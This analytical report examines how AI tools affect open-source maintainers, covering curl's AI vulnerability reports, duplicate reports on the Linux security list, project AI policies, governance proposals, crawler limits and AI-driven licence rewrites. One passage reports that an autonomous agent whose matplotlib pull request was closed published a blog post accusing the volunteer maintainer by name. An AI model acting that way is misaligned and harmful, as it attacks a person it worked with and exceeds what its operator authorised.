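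An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model had a similar result on a smaller scale. In May it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the team accepted one. Three described limitations already in the documentation, and the other was an ordinary bug.

Stenberg doesn't say how many hours the November findings took. At the 2025 rate of 1.5 to 12 hours per report, 45 reports would take about 70 to 540 hours. The upper figure would mean 90 hours each for the six team members in two weeks, so the true total must be well below it. Even 70 hours is a lot for a mostly part-time team, and the estimate doesn't include writing the fixes. Some of the proposed patches were almost right, but most of the problems needed a person to read the long report and write the fix. On 18 November, eleven of the problems were still waiting.

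In return, five vulnerabilities and about three dozen bugs were identified, most of which no user had ever run into. That looks like a poor use of scarce time. The case for continuing is that nobody can tell in advance which finding will be the next serious one, and attackers can run similar tools. Aisle, a security company that also uses AI, has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl. By mid-November, the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the bounty had produced in its first six years. This work has made curl safer for its users, few of whom know who did it.

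The labelling of findings greatly affected maintainers' workload. In September, as Stenberg wrote in his letter of the 25th, Aisle sent curl 160 bugs it had found while looking for vulnerabilities, clearly marked as not being vulnerabilities. Many came with patches. The maintainers chose which to fix, in any order and with no deadline. Anthropic's 36 ordinary bugs were similar, but each was reported as a possible vulnerability, so the team had to assess it promptly. If the scanner had sorted its findings as Aisle did, the team would have received the same bugs without most of the urgency.

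In early December, Anthropic sent another 25 findings, all rated low. The team put them aside until after its next release. Stenberg had already written that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

As at curl, checking findings elsewhere can cost far more than the search that produced them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. An engineer spending half an hour reviewing each one would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast sells security products and has an interest in making raw scans look expensive, but the arithmetic is simple. Checking will cost less only if the scanner sends fewer findings or gives reviewers enough proof to decide faster.

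### The Linux security list

People who run the same AI tool on the same code tend to find the same flaws. If ten people each report the same three bugs, a team receives 30 reports about three bugs. Stenberg noticed such duplicates at curl in the spring.

Security reports became a bigger problem for the Linux kernel, whose developers receive them on a private mailing list. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle them, wrote in spring 2026 that the list was getting between five and ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Most of the new reports were correct, and the list had to bring in more maintainers to help. Almost every day, it also received duplicate reports of a bug from different people, which had not happened before.

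Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, complained in May that duplicate reports had made the list almost unmanageable. He argued that a bug anyone can find with a common AI tool is hardly a secret, and that a private list makes duplication worse because reporters can't see what others have sent. Curl's October policy follows similar reasoning, and someone about to report a minor flaw can now search the open issues first.

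The kernel has hundreds of active developers, many of them employed by large companies, so it can recruit more people when a list gets too many reports. Briefly's *AI slop got better, so now maintainers have more work* reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, also saw less slop and more valid reports but warned that smaller teams may struggle with the volume. How many reports a project can handle depends on who is available to read them, and curl has six people to do so.

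### Objections to a rejection

Turning down a contribution can also take time, because the contributor may object. Stenberg has described reporters who go to extreme lengths to argue that their finding is critical. One person challenged curl's decision not to issue a CVE for a bug involving web addresses that begin with a dot, which are not valid on the public internet. Stenberg had to explain the decision to MITRE, which runs the CVE system, in February, May and June 2026. MITRE then agreed with him. He doesn't mention any AI involvement in this case, and people can wear out maintainers without it.

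In February 2026 an autonomous agent submitted a pull request to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, intended to make the code slightly faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it because the project wanted a human behind each contribution and had reserved that task for beginners. The agent then published a blog post that named Shambaugh, accused him of gatekeeping and speculated about his motives. It later posted an apology.

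Shambaugh did not know at first who was running the agent, or whether that person had asked for the post. An angry human contributor could have written something similar, but would have had to spend an evening on it and be willing to be identified. An agent can research a maintainer's history and publish an attack in minutes, and the person responsible may stay anonymous. One incident can't show how often this happens, but maintainers who have read about it may hesitate to close an agent's pull request.

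### Surveys of burnout, pay and quitting

The accounts from curl, Linux and matplotlib are good evidence that a problem exists and of how it works, and curl's public reports also record when each change happened. The accounts can't show what share of maintainers are overloaded, because these are famous projects whose maintainers chose to write about their experiences. Security researchers gain more recognition from a flaw in curl than from one in a library with 40 users, so the typical maintainer probably receives far fewer reports. But curl has a full-time leader, paying customers and a practised security team, so a lone volunteer might find one report a week harder to handle than curl's team would find ten.

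Surveys reach more ordinary projects but provide limited information about AI. The newest large survey, by Afroz and colleagues, did not measure burnout.

In late 2025, psychology researcher Miranda Heath studied burnout for the Open Source Pledge, a campaign that asks companies to pay maintainers. She interviewed seven developers and reviewed earlier research and developers' own writing. The causes she identified included workload, difficulty getting paid, hostile users and an excessive sense of responsibility, which is close to what Stenberg describes. The interviews can help explain how burnout develops, but seven are too few to estimate how common it is.

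The most-quoted figures come from Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of business customers and so had a commercial interest in the subject. In its 2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers, about 60 percent were unpaid, and about 60 percent had quit a project or considered quitting. Respondents chose to take part, so the survey has no useful response rate. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and those who had already left were probably harder to reach.

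The share of maintainers who told Tidelift they had thought about quitting hardly changed across its surveys, at 59 percent in 2021, 58 percent in 2023 and 60 percent in 2024. Most respondents had therefore thought about leaving before ChatGPT was released, which fits Eghbal's 2020 account of overloaded reviewers. The surveys are the closest available measure of burnout over time, but each questioned a different group of volunteers, and people also think about quitting for reasons other than burnout, such as a new job or a new baby. The series also ended before coding agents became common in 2025, so it can't show whether they have made things worse.

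To measure any change in burnout, researchers would need to ask the same maintainers the same questions each year and track those who leave. A random sample of projects, including small ones, would also show whether curl's experience is typical. Without such data, it is reasonable to believe Stenberg about the pressure on curl, but not to claim that AI has raised burnout among maintainers generally.

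The share of maintainers whom AI helps is just as uncertain. In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, 48 percent of respondents favoured using AI reviewers, but that measures willingness to use them, not whether they help. Curl's maintainers clearly find AI useful. AI scanners led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl in the eight to ten months before May 2026, and AI tools review its pull requests alongside people. Stenberg believes that curl would merge worse code without these tools.

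## Rules that projects and platforms have adopted

Curl's team went through several rules because people soon found ways round the early ones. Other projects have adopted rules since 2025, and it makes sense to treat them all as trials. Any rule takes time to administer and turns away some people the project would have wanted, so it is worth keeping only if its benefits outweigh these drawbacks. Few projects have published figures that would show whether they do. Most of the rules cover every use of AI, from code pasted out of a chatbot to an agent working alone, because reviewers often can't tell how AI was used.

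### Disclosure in the Linux kernel

It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the kernel's rules to a 2025 meeting of maintainers, where the developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written consensus. Levin offered to write it down but not to enforce it. The resulting page in the Linux kernel documentation, *AI Coding Assistants*, came out with Linux 7.0. Only a human may add the Signed-off-by line, which certifies the right to submit the code, and that person takes full responsibility for it. Contributors who used AI were also to add an Assisted-by line naming the tool and model. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, later shortened this to "LLM".

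Developers never agreed on what the line was for. An earlier version of the document gave the purpose as tracking AI's changing role in kernel development. In July 2026 Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement, because many people ignored it and nobody had explained why the project wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman replied on the mailing list that he had no interest in statistics but needed to know how to review a patch. David Hildenbrand, another maintainer, didn't find the line useful for that, because he still couldn't tell from it how the contributor had used AI, and he learned nothing from its absence. Another message to the list raised the question of how much help should count, since one person may submit whatever a single prompt produced while another checks the output carefully.

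Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Levin found the line disclosing AI use in about 10 percent of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3, although developers believe AI use is much wider. If the true share was 40 percent, then 30 of every 90 commits without the line also involved AI, and a reviewer who assumed those 90 were human work would have been wrong about a third of them.

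By October, Kroah-Hartman supported removing the line, and the current document no longer includes it. Maintainers still want to know how a patch came about. According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they suggested explaining this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. LPAR objects that the change could weaken the kernel's licence, which requires companies that distribute modified versions to share their code. US copyright doesn't protect AI-generated material, so a licence is harder to enforce if nobody can tell which parts people wrote. The legal question is real, but the label was already a poor record because it appeared on one commit in ten.

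The rest of the document is more demanding and addresses AI tools directly. An assistant that finds a non-trivial bug must try to reproduce it, write a fix, build and test the fix, and state whatever it could not do. It must never send anything itself. Nobody can check an Assisted-by line, but a maintainer can run a reproducer to see whether it works.

The kernel also uses AI to review patches. In *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, Posch (2026) describes a review bot called Sashiko and a budget for Meta's models. Posch also reports that developers run several frontier models on each patch to filter out invented problems. Few volunteer projects could count on a company to pay for that.

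### Human responsibility at LLVM

LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, adopted a stricter policy in January 2026. The project said it made the change because AI-assisted nuisance contributions had increased during 2025. Its Project Council accepted the proposal after a public discussion showed broad support.

LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* lets contributors use any tool but requires them to read everything it produces before asking for a review, answer questions about it, and label substantial AI-generated content. A change should be worth more to the project than the time reviewers spend on it. LLVM calls a change that fails this test "extractive", a term it borrows from Eghbal. The judgement depends on evidence as well as effort, and the policy's example of a valuable pull request came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks compiler optimisations.

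LLVM bars agents from acting in its spaces without human approval. This rules out automated reviewers that post unchecked comments, so a bot like the kernel's would need an exception. The council has granted an exception to a bot that maintains build files.

LLVM also forbids contributors, even experienced ones, from using AI on tasks labelled "good first issue". These tasks are seldom urgent, and the project keeps them so that newcomers can learn the code. Without such a rule, poor AI-written submissions can swamp a beginner's task within 24 hours, as Craig McLuckie, co-founder of the software company Stacklok, says in InfoQ's *AI "Vibe Coding" Threatens Open Source as Maintainers Face Crisis*. But the rule also excludes beginners who would have learned the code by having an AI tool explain it, and LLVM can't easily detect those who use one without saying so.

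When a maintainer thinks a pull request breaks the policy, they first post a standard reply asking for more justification. The pull request is then labelled so that other reviewers don't spend time on it, and if the contributor doesn't improve the change, moderators can lock the conversation. The policy leaves the decision to maintainers and describes no appeal process. Enforcement therefore takes little effort, though a newcomer with a good but badly explained change has little recourse.

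### Bans and closed pull requests

Ghostty, a terminal program started by Mitchell Hashimoto, gave up on disclosure sooner than Linux did. It made disclosure mandatory in August 2025 and moved to zero tolerance in January 2026, according to the timeline *OSS Is Going Just Great*. InfoQ reports that under the newer rule, people who submitted AI-written code without approval faced a ban. Ghostty's own maintainers use AI daily, and Hashimoto said the aim was quality, regardless of how people wrote the code.

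The drawing library tldraw went further that month and began automatically closing every outside pull request. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, had found that his own AI scripts were writing poor issues. Contributors fed these to their AI tools, which produced pull requests for problems that didn't exist. The project had therefore caused some of the unwanted pull requests itself, and better issues might have reduced their number. But closing all of them takes almost no work, and maintainers don't have to guess who used AI.

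Gentoo and NetBSD have both banned AI-written code. Enforcing such a ban requires maintainers to tell whether AI wrote a contribution, which RedMonk's Kate Holterhoff expected to become practically impossible within a year or two. Saffron, who helps maintain the forum software Discourse, had already called these bans unenforceable in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome* (2025), because carefully finished AI-assisted code can look the same as human code. Saffron proposed sorting changes by readiness instead. Under this proposal, someone exploring an idea with an agent can share a branch or a short video, but should open a pull request only after reading and testing every line.

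Bans also fall hardest on contributors who disclose their use of AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, De Icaza (2026) describes offering a small, production-tested fix to Godot, a game engine, which rejected it under its guidelines after he disclosed that he had used AI. The fix was one of 60 to 80 improvements that his team had built and tested in its own copy of Godot, and the rest may now stay there. Godot might have merged the same fix from a contributor who hadn't disclosed using AI. One rejection can't show how many good changes Godot loses, and its reviewers were already struggling with poor AI-written pull requests. Still, if disclosure leads to rejection, fewer contributors will disclose, which makes the ban harder to enforce.

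Projects can reject some AI-generated contributions without a rule about AI. In November 2025, the maintainers of the OCaml programming language rejected an AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines, which a size limit would also have excluded.

### Vouching and limits on pull requests

In February 2026 Hashimoto released Vouch, a system in which people need an explicit vouch before they can take part in a project. It doesn't depend on detecting AI. It burdens established members, who have to get to know a newcomer before vouching, and newcomers who don't know anybody. A developer who finds one bug in a library they use at work may not think an introduction is worth the trouble. Vouching for a person also doesn't guarantee that they will check their agent's next change.

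GitHub can apply rules to every project it hosts, but it was slow to do so. It introduced AI-written issues in May 2025 without giving maintainers a way to filter them. InfoQ quotes Stefan Prodan, who maintains the deployment tool Flux CD, as arguing that platforms gain from inflated contribution figures. GitHub considered a "kill switch" for pull requests in February 2026. Baltes and colleagues note that in June it limited how many open pull requests a user without write access may have.

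A limit of this kind takes little effort to run and treats everyone alike, but it only caps how many pull requests a person can have open at once. With a limit of two, someone whose pull request is closed in the morning can send another in the afternoon, so maintainers who review quickly get more work than those who review slowly. The limit also doesn't stop a hundred strangers from sending one pull request each, and in the study by Afroz and colleagues, merge rates fell most among one-time contributors. It works best against a single person who has an agent attempt to fix every open issue in a weekend.

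### A bug fix under Ostrom's principles

Baltes and colleagues propose a fuller set of rules, based on Ostrom's eight principles and on their earlier study of 1,154 posts in which developers discussed AI slop. In one of those posts, a team said it had six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day.

| Ostrom's principle | Proposal for software projects |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | State what evidence a contribution needs before anyone reviews it |
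| Rules that suit local conditions | Require more evidence for risky changes and when reviewers are short of time |
| A say in the rules | Let contributors and reviewers set the requirements together |
| Monitoring | Show the evidence beside the code and check that the tests can catch errors |
| Graduated penalties | Return incomplete work first, and restrict people who keep breaking the rules |
| Ways to settle disputes | Let reviewers request an explanation and contributors appeal to a named person |
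| The right to organise | Give maintainers control over what comes in, and have employers respect project rules |
| Nested layers | Take problems to the tool developers, employers and teachers who can fix the causes |

For example, an agent has written a fix for the switch to summer time in the invented calendar package from earlier, and the developer wants to submit it. The developer fills in a form about which AI tools they used, which parts they checked by hand, and how. They have read every changed line, and they name the agent and attach a test. A link to the agent's session log lets the reviewer look up why the agent made a particular change.

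Before a person reviews an agent's bug fix, the project's tools run the new test on the old code, where it should fail, and on the fixed code, where it should pass. A test that passes both times doesn't detect the bug. The tools can also put small deliberate errors into the code to see whether the tests fail. Neither check is enough if the code and the test share a mistake. For example, if the agent assumed that daylight saving always moves clocks by a full hour, both would be wrong for Lord Howe Island in Australia, where clocks move by 30 minutes.

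A reviewer who knows about time zones might spot this. Because it is the developer's first contribution, the reviewer can ask for a walkthrough, where the developer explains the changed lines and how the test shows the intended behaviour. Walkthroughs take up both the reviewer's and the developer's time, so Baltes and colleagues would reserve them mainly for newcomers and people whose earlier work had problems.

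If the test is missing, the maintainer returns the pull request and says what to add. A developer who repeatedly lies about having used AI gets a lower limit on open pull requests or loses the right to merge. Losing the right to merge doesn't affect outside contributors, who never had it. If the maintainer rejects the fix and the developer thinks this is unfair, a designated maintainer decides. In a package with only one maintainer, the same person would hear the appeal, so small projects would need someone from outside to do it.

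The same evidence requirements apply to code written without AI, so projects don't have to detect which code is AI-written. This means more paperwork for a regular contributor who wants to correct a typo, so a documentation fix would need only a short description. Baltes and colleagues report no trial of the whole scheme. They want projects to record review effort, rework and defects before and after adopting it, and to count the useful contributions that AI review tools wrongly reject. Projects that are too busy to review their pull requests may also lack the time to collect these numbers, and Baltes and colleagues suggest that foundations collect them with money from companies and public funders.

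### Strangers who can come back under a new name

The first row of the table departs from Ostrom more than it seems to. Her boundaries defined who could use a resource, while the proposal's define what a contribution must contain. Open source projects have good reason to prefer the proposal's kind, because they want to accept fixes from anybody. But small fines do little to deter an agent's operator who is anonymous and may never return.

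A general form of the condition for fines in Ostrom's herding game shows why. Let *s* be the hours that a contributor saves by not checking an agent's work, and *V* the hours that a penalty costs them. Maintainers penalise careless contributions with probability *p* and careful ones, by mistake, with probability *q*. Fear of the penalty makes checking worthwhile only if

(*p* − *q*)*V* > *s*.

Suppose checking takes an hour and the penalty is a ban, which the contributor can escape by spending ten minutes on a new account. Then *V* is one sixth of an hour, and even a maintainer who never makes a mistake can't deter carelessness. If getting back in takes ten hours of useful participation, the condition holds even when *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.1. But an honest newcomer also has to put in those ten hours before sending a first patch.

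Vouching raises *V* in this way, and verified identities would too. Verification makes it harder to return under a new name, but it excludes people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and proof of identity doesn't show whether someone understood the code. Linux's Signed-off-by line puts a human name on each patch, but adding it takes so little effort that it deters only people who care about their reputation.

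A contributor's record contains more information than an identity document, and it takes time to build, which gives people something to lose. Agents may make these records less reliable, because an operator could use them to build an impressive one in a weekend from dozens of harmless fixes across many projects. A record within a single project, where the same reviewers have seen someone respond to criticism, is harder to fake but doesn't help someone who is new to that project.

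Many repositories now contain instruction files for coding agents, usually about how to build and test the software. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, propose adding a project's contribution rules in a form that agents can read. Their Agent Governance Manifest lists which parts of the code are risky, what evidence a change to each part needs, and which decisions a maintainer must make. The calendar package could class its time-zone code as risky and require a regression test for changes to it, so that an agent could prepare the test before its user opened a pull request. None of the 50 repositories the researchers examined had a project-wide arrangement of this kind.

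They tested the idea with 15 reviewers and 15 contributors. The reviewers identified a change's exact risk level in 37 of 38 cases with the manifest's materials and in 15 of 37 without them. The contributors completed 45 tasks with the manifest's support, and 41 of the resulting evidence packages passed a strict format check. The results are encouraging, but the reviewers' task partly measures whether people can find information that the format is designed to display. It doesn't show that reviewers would catch more bugs or finish sooner in a real project.

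Machine-readable rules should help most with well-meaning people who have never opened the contributing guide, since their agents can read it for them. An operator who wants to ignore the rules can tell the agent to skip the file. In Ostrom's terms, a manifest makes the rules clearer but doesn't make anyone more likely to return.

### Whether projects still need outside patches

De Icaza argues for staying open based on his experience with SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal programs. He estimates that 80 percent of its pull requests now involve AI, and users who once sent him complaints now often send patches. The early AI-assisted changes he found in people's private copies treated symptoms and weren't worth merging, but over the past year most have been close to a correct fix. He runs two AI review tools on each pull request before reading it himself, and if a contributor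 disappears, he may finish the work and merge it.

He pays for the review tools and has the experience to judge what they find, and he admits that a few overstretched maintainers would struggle to do this at a larger scale. His account also suggests that rules can go out of date. Hashimoto and Ruiz wrote theirs in January 2026, and if patches have improved elsewhere as they have at SwiftTerm, a rule that used to block mostly poor patches may now be rejecting many useful ones.

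Better agents also strengthen the case for closing projects to outside patches. Ruiz asked why he would want someone else to write the code if that had become the easy part. If a maintainer's own agent can produce a fix in ten minutes, and a stranger's version takes an hour to check, the maintainer saves time by declining the patch and asking for a clear description of the bug. The maintainer still has to check the agent's fix, but knows its instructions and doesn't have to wonder about a stranger's motives.

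De Icaza would reply that each pull request shows that somebody hit a real problem and cared enough to solve it. A good bug report can show that too, so a project that closes pull requests but still reads its issues loses less than he implies. But it does lose fixes that people have already run in production for months, which a maintainer's agent can't reproduce in an afternoon.

A project that closes its pull requests also loses a way to find new maintainers. In its policy, LLVM gives the need for future maintainers as a reason to review newcomers' changes, and Afroz and colleagues warn about the same loss. A company such as the one behind tldraw can hire its next developer, but a volunteer project would have to recruit in another way, such as inviting people who write careful bug reports or running a mentoring programme. Both take up time that the rule was meant to save.

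## Limiting, licensing and charging for access

Site operators can control what programs take from a site by asking crawlers to stay away, slowing them down, offering them a less resource-intensive way to get the same data, or charging them. Most of these tools target crawlers and are rather poorly suited to an agent that opens a few pages for one person.

### Asking crawlers to stay away

The oldest tool is robots.txt, a text file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should avoid. The operator can address all crawlers or name particular ones, and needs only two lines to ask a company to keep its crawler off the whole site. Nothing enforces these requests, and Petrillo and Müller report that some bots on Wikimedia's sites fetch pages the file excludes and evade rate limits.

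Crawlers' names don't reliably show what their owners will do with the pages, so Noroozian and colleagues ask for a standard that at least separates AI crawlers from search engines and web archives. The IETF, the internet standards body, has a working group on this. Its current draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, eds., 2026), has two categories of use: search and training generative AI models. A site that welcomes search engines but not training would publish "train-ai=n, search=y". If two statements about the same page conflict, the more restrictive one applies, although a contract can override both.

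The draft's two categories, search and training, don't cover AI-written summaries or agents that open a page to answer a user's question, which are the uses most likely to replace human visits. The draft defines search as directing people to the original page and explicitly excludes AI-written summaries. Writing a summary isn't training either, so an operator who wants links from Google but no AI Overviews cannot express that. The group had discussed a category for AI output, but according to IETF minutes from March 2026, it had removed many contentious terms from the vocabulary after an earlier version failed to win consensus.

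The group had already moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. The draft of 19 August 2026 still carried a notice that it did not reflect consensus. Even under a finished standard, whoever receives the file would decide whether to comply. The standard could matter most where the law gives force to statements of preference, because a company could no longer claim to have misunderstood a vague one.

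In June 2025, Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the licences on Wikipedia's text, proposed a different kind of request called CC signals, which would let the steward of a collection allow AI use on certain conditions. A developer might have to credit the source, support the steward with money or help in kind, support the wider commons, or keep the resulting AI system open. Noroozian and colleagues explain that the existing licences don't do this because Creative Commons designed them to spread material, and they don't distinguish between purposes.

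The CC signals proposal resembles Ostrom's second principle, which ties what people take to what they contribute. But the farmers she studied could see who was taking water, while a museum that asks for credit can't easily tell whether a model was trained on its photographs. CC signals therefore depend on AI developers caring about their reputation, or on a law or contract that makes the conditions binding.

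### Slowing programs down

A rate limit caps how many requests a visitor may make in a given time. In 2026 Wikimedia introduced rate limits across its APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data. At the end of 2025, about a third of API requests came from programs that had not logged in. The first two columns below come from MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits*, which describes the limits as subject to change. The third column shows how long it would take to fetch the English Wikipedia's roughly seven million articles one at a time.

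| Visitor | Requests per hour | Time for seven million articles |
|---|---|---|
| Program identified only by its network address | 500 | 19 months |
| Browser, not logged in | 1,000 | almost 10 months |
| Program that logs in | 10,000 | 29 days |

Wikimedia sets much higher limits for bots that volunteers have approved and for tools that run on its own servers. Anyone who exceeds a limit receives an error message, usually with the waiting time before they can try again.

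These limits are effective against a program that stays at one address but much weaker against scrapers that use home connections. With 20,000 addresses each making 500 requests an hour, a scraper could fetch all seven million articles in 42 minutes. Wikimedia has also planned to slow programs that don't identify themselves, in steps from ten requests a second to one, and then block them. Some operators respond by making their bots look human. heise online's *Wikipedia* describes a surge of apparent readers in May and June 2025, many from Brazil, that the foundation later attributed largely to bots built to evade its detection.

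Limits can also depend on how much work a request causes. Crossref, which runs an open database of scholarly publications, began setting different limits for different types of request on 21 July 2026. It expects the change to affect only a few users, who send large numbers of complex requests from several addresses (*Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability*, 2026). Setting limits by type of request makes more sense than counting every request equally, as Wikimedia's trouble with database queries showed.

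Proof-of-work gates such as Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in 2025, make visitors do a calculation before they see the page. The server sends the browser a piece of text. The browser must find a number that, when added to the text, produces a scrambled code beginning with several zeros. It can only do this by trying one number after another, but the server can check the answer in a single step. Each digit of the code has 16 possible values, so a puzzle that demands *d* zeros takes on average

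16^*d* tries.

Four zeros take 65,536 tries, a short wait on a modern computer. The browser then gets a pass for later visits.

A scraper that visited 20,000 addresses a minute and solved one such puzzle for each would have to make about 22 million tries a second. A handful of processor cores running efficient code can manage that, so the calculation is little obstacle to a determined scraper. Anubis mainly stops simpler scrapers that don't run JavaScript. Raising the difficulty to six zeros would multiply the work by 256, but the delay would become a problem for people with old phones long before it did for a company with a data centre. An agent that operates a real browser solves the puzzle as its user would.

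### Selling a better connection to free data

Bulk downloads often make crawling unnecessary. Willison (2025) argued that nobody has an excuse for crawling Wikipedia, given how much of it anyone can download in bulk. The dispute over Wikimedia's missing media dump showed that this argument applied to the text but not to the images.

A dump is also out of date as soon as somebody edits an article, and companies will pay for freshness. The foundation sells it through Wikimedia Enterprise, a service for businesses that use a lot of its data. Wikimedia Enterprise listed these prices in mid-2026:

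| Service | Free | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a whole project | Monthly | Daily, from $5 per gigabyte |
| Single articles on request | A limited number | From 1 cent per request |
| Live stream of every change | – | From $100,000 a year |

The service's pages give different figures for how many articles a user can request for free, from 5,000 to 50,000 a month. At the lowest listed price, requesting each English article once would cost about $70,000, but the monthly copy contains the same text and is free. Customers pay no royalties and may keep the data indefinitely, because the data's open licences don't change.

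Google became the first customer in 2022. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity*. The foundation did not disclose the terms.

In the year to June 2025, Wikimedia Enterprise's revenue rose to $8.3 million, from $3.4 million the year before, and it made its first annual profit, of $3.9 million. Revenue averaged about $640,000 for each of its 13 commercial customers, though some were on trial and others paid in kind. Providing the service cost $1.2 million, and most of the other spending went on staff. By then the business had repaid what the Wikimedia Foundation put into it and had $646,000 left over.

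The $8.3 million was only 4 percent of the foundation's revenue. The foundation caps Enterprise's share at 30 percent so that readers' donations remain its main source of money. Enterprise's revenue could grow about tenfold before reaching that cap if the foundation's other income stayed the same.

Wikimedia Enterprise reports that its long-term contracts have helped reduce the burden of scraping, but it gives no figure. The contracts haven't eliminated it, since scrapers caused the Wikidata outage in May 2026. A company willing to hide its crawler can still get the current text without paying, so the paid service mostly attracts customers who want reliability, support or a good relationship with Wikimedia.

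### Pay-per-crawl and Stack Overflow's archive

Few websites could run a sales department like Enterprise's. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for many sites, began testing a simpler alternative called pay-per-crawl in July 2025. A site's operator sets a price per page. A crawler that requests a page without offering to pay receives a "payment required" message with the price, and can then repeat the request and agree to pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site.

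Charging crawlers by the page may earn small projects very little. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per page, a project with 2,000 pages of documentation that five companies each crawl once a month would earn $10 a month. A site with 10 million pages would earn $10,000 from each full crawl. Payment also depends on the crawler identifying itself, since a scraper that looks like a reader on a home connection gets the page free.

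Stack Overflow sells individual companies access to its archive under contract. Its position is unusual because volunteers publish their answers under a Creative Commons licence that already lets anyone reuse them, even commercially, with credit and on the same terms. The company can't sell exclusive rights to the text, but it can sell fast, organised access and a contract, which a cautious legal department may value more than the text.

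Free copies of the archive still exist, but since 2024 people who download one from the site have had to confirm that they don't want it for training a language model. Wikimedia puts no such condition on its monthly copies. The condition protects the company's sales, but it is hard to reconcile with a licence that allows reuse for any purpose.

### The package registries' appeal

Package registries have a simpler case for charging, because their heaviest users are often companies that repeatedly download the same files. On 23 September 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and seven other organisations published a joint appeal, OpenSSF's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025). Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025) lists the other signatories, which include the organisations behind PyPI, the Rust registry crates.io, Maven Central for Java and Packagist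 for PHP. GitHub, which owns npm, did not sign.

The signatories blamed automated build systems, security scanners and short-lived workspaces that download everything again each time. According to LWN's *Open Infrastructure is Not Free*, they said generative AI and agents were increasing this "often wasteful" use. They called their funding dangerously fragile and warned that they might have to change how they provide and price access.

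Their main joint step since then has been the Sustaining Package Registries Working Group, which registry leaders formed under the Linux Foundation with economic sustainability among its goals. The Rust Foundation puts total downloads in 2025 at close to 10 trillion. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (May 2026) reported that AI coding agents had added to the pressure, and drew attention to the less visible work of a small number of staff and volunteers.

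Even a tiny charge could matter. At a thousandth of a cent per download, 10 trillion downloads would bring in $100 million. In practice, the registries would collect much less, because they want to keep ordinary use free and because heavy users would start keeping their own copies. But those copies would also help the registries by saving bandwidth.

Charging for downloads is a suitable way to ration a registry's limited bandwidth. It does little about the problem in the Koren model, where maintainers lose contact with the people who use their packages. The money would go to the registry, and a well-funded registry can still distribute packages that nobody maintains.

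### Copyleft and rewriting with AI

Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft licence, anyone may use and change a program, but those who distribute a changed version must share its source code under the same licence. Williams describes this requirement as a defence against defectors, people who would take shared software, improve it and keep the improvements to themselves. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, require little more than keeping the copyright notice.

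Copyleft rests on copyright, which protects the code as written but not what the program does, so a company has always been free to write its own program with the same functions. The careful way to do this is a clean-room rewrite, in which one team studies the original and writes a description, and a second team that has never seen the code works only from that description. Few companies did this, because rewriting a large program could take years.

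AI greatly reduces the work of rewriting software. Dan Blanchard maintains chardet, a Python library that detects which character encoding a text file uses. In March 2026, he released a new version that he had rewritten with Claude, and replaced the library's copyleft licence with the MIT licence. Blanchard said he had started from an empty repository, and a comparison found little overlap with the old code. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence, because someone who had worked on the old code for years could not do a clean-room rewrite.

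Low overlap suggests that the new version doesn't copy the old one's wording, which matters under copyright law. Pilgrim's side can answer that the clean-room method exists to rule out copying that a text comparison might miss, such as copying the structure of the code. An AI model may also have trained on the original, even if nobody showed it the code during the rewrite. And if US law gives no copyright to AI-generated material, the developer of a rewrite may be unable to enforce any licence on it, including a permissive one.

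Even a lawful rewrite can defeat the purpose of copyleft. Let *S* be what sharing its changes would cost a company, *R* the price of a rewrite, and *U* the cost of maintaining a separate version. The company has a financial reason to accept copyleft as long as

*S* < *R* + *U*.

If sharing its code would cost a company $500,000 in lost sales and a rewrite would cost $2 million, the company shares. If agents cut the cost of the rewrite to $10,000, the decision depends on whether maintaining the new code would cost more than $490,000. The future of copyleft therefore depends more on how much agents lower the cost of maintaining a rewritten program than on how much they lower the cost of producing it.

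### Curl in Rust

Two recent rewrites of curl give some idea of both costs. Neither involves copyleft, because curl's permissive licence already lets companies put curl in closed products. The usual argument for a rewrite is safety. Curl is written in C, which makes it easy to misuse memory and create a security hole, and Rust prevents most such mistakes.

A project called urlx came first, and another group followed in November 2026 with a version of curl that it said had cost $8,600. Stenberg counted 340,000 lines of Rust in the second version, compared with 185,000 lines of C in the original. He was impressed that agents could do this in a few weeks, but thought the task suited them unusually well. Curl's contributors had written detailed documentation and thousands of tests, which in effect gave a complete specification to anyone who wanted to copy it. Models had also been training on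 its code for years.

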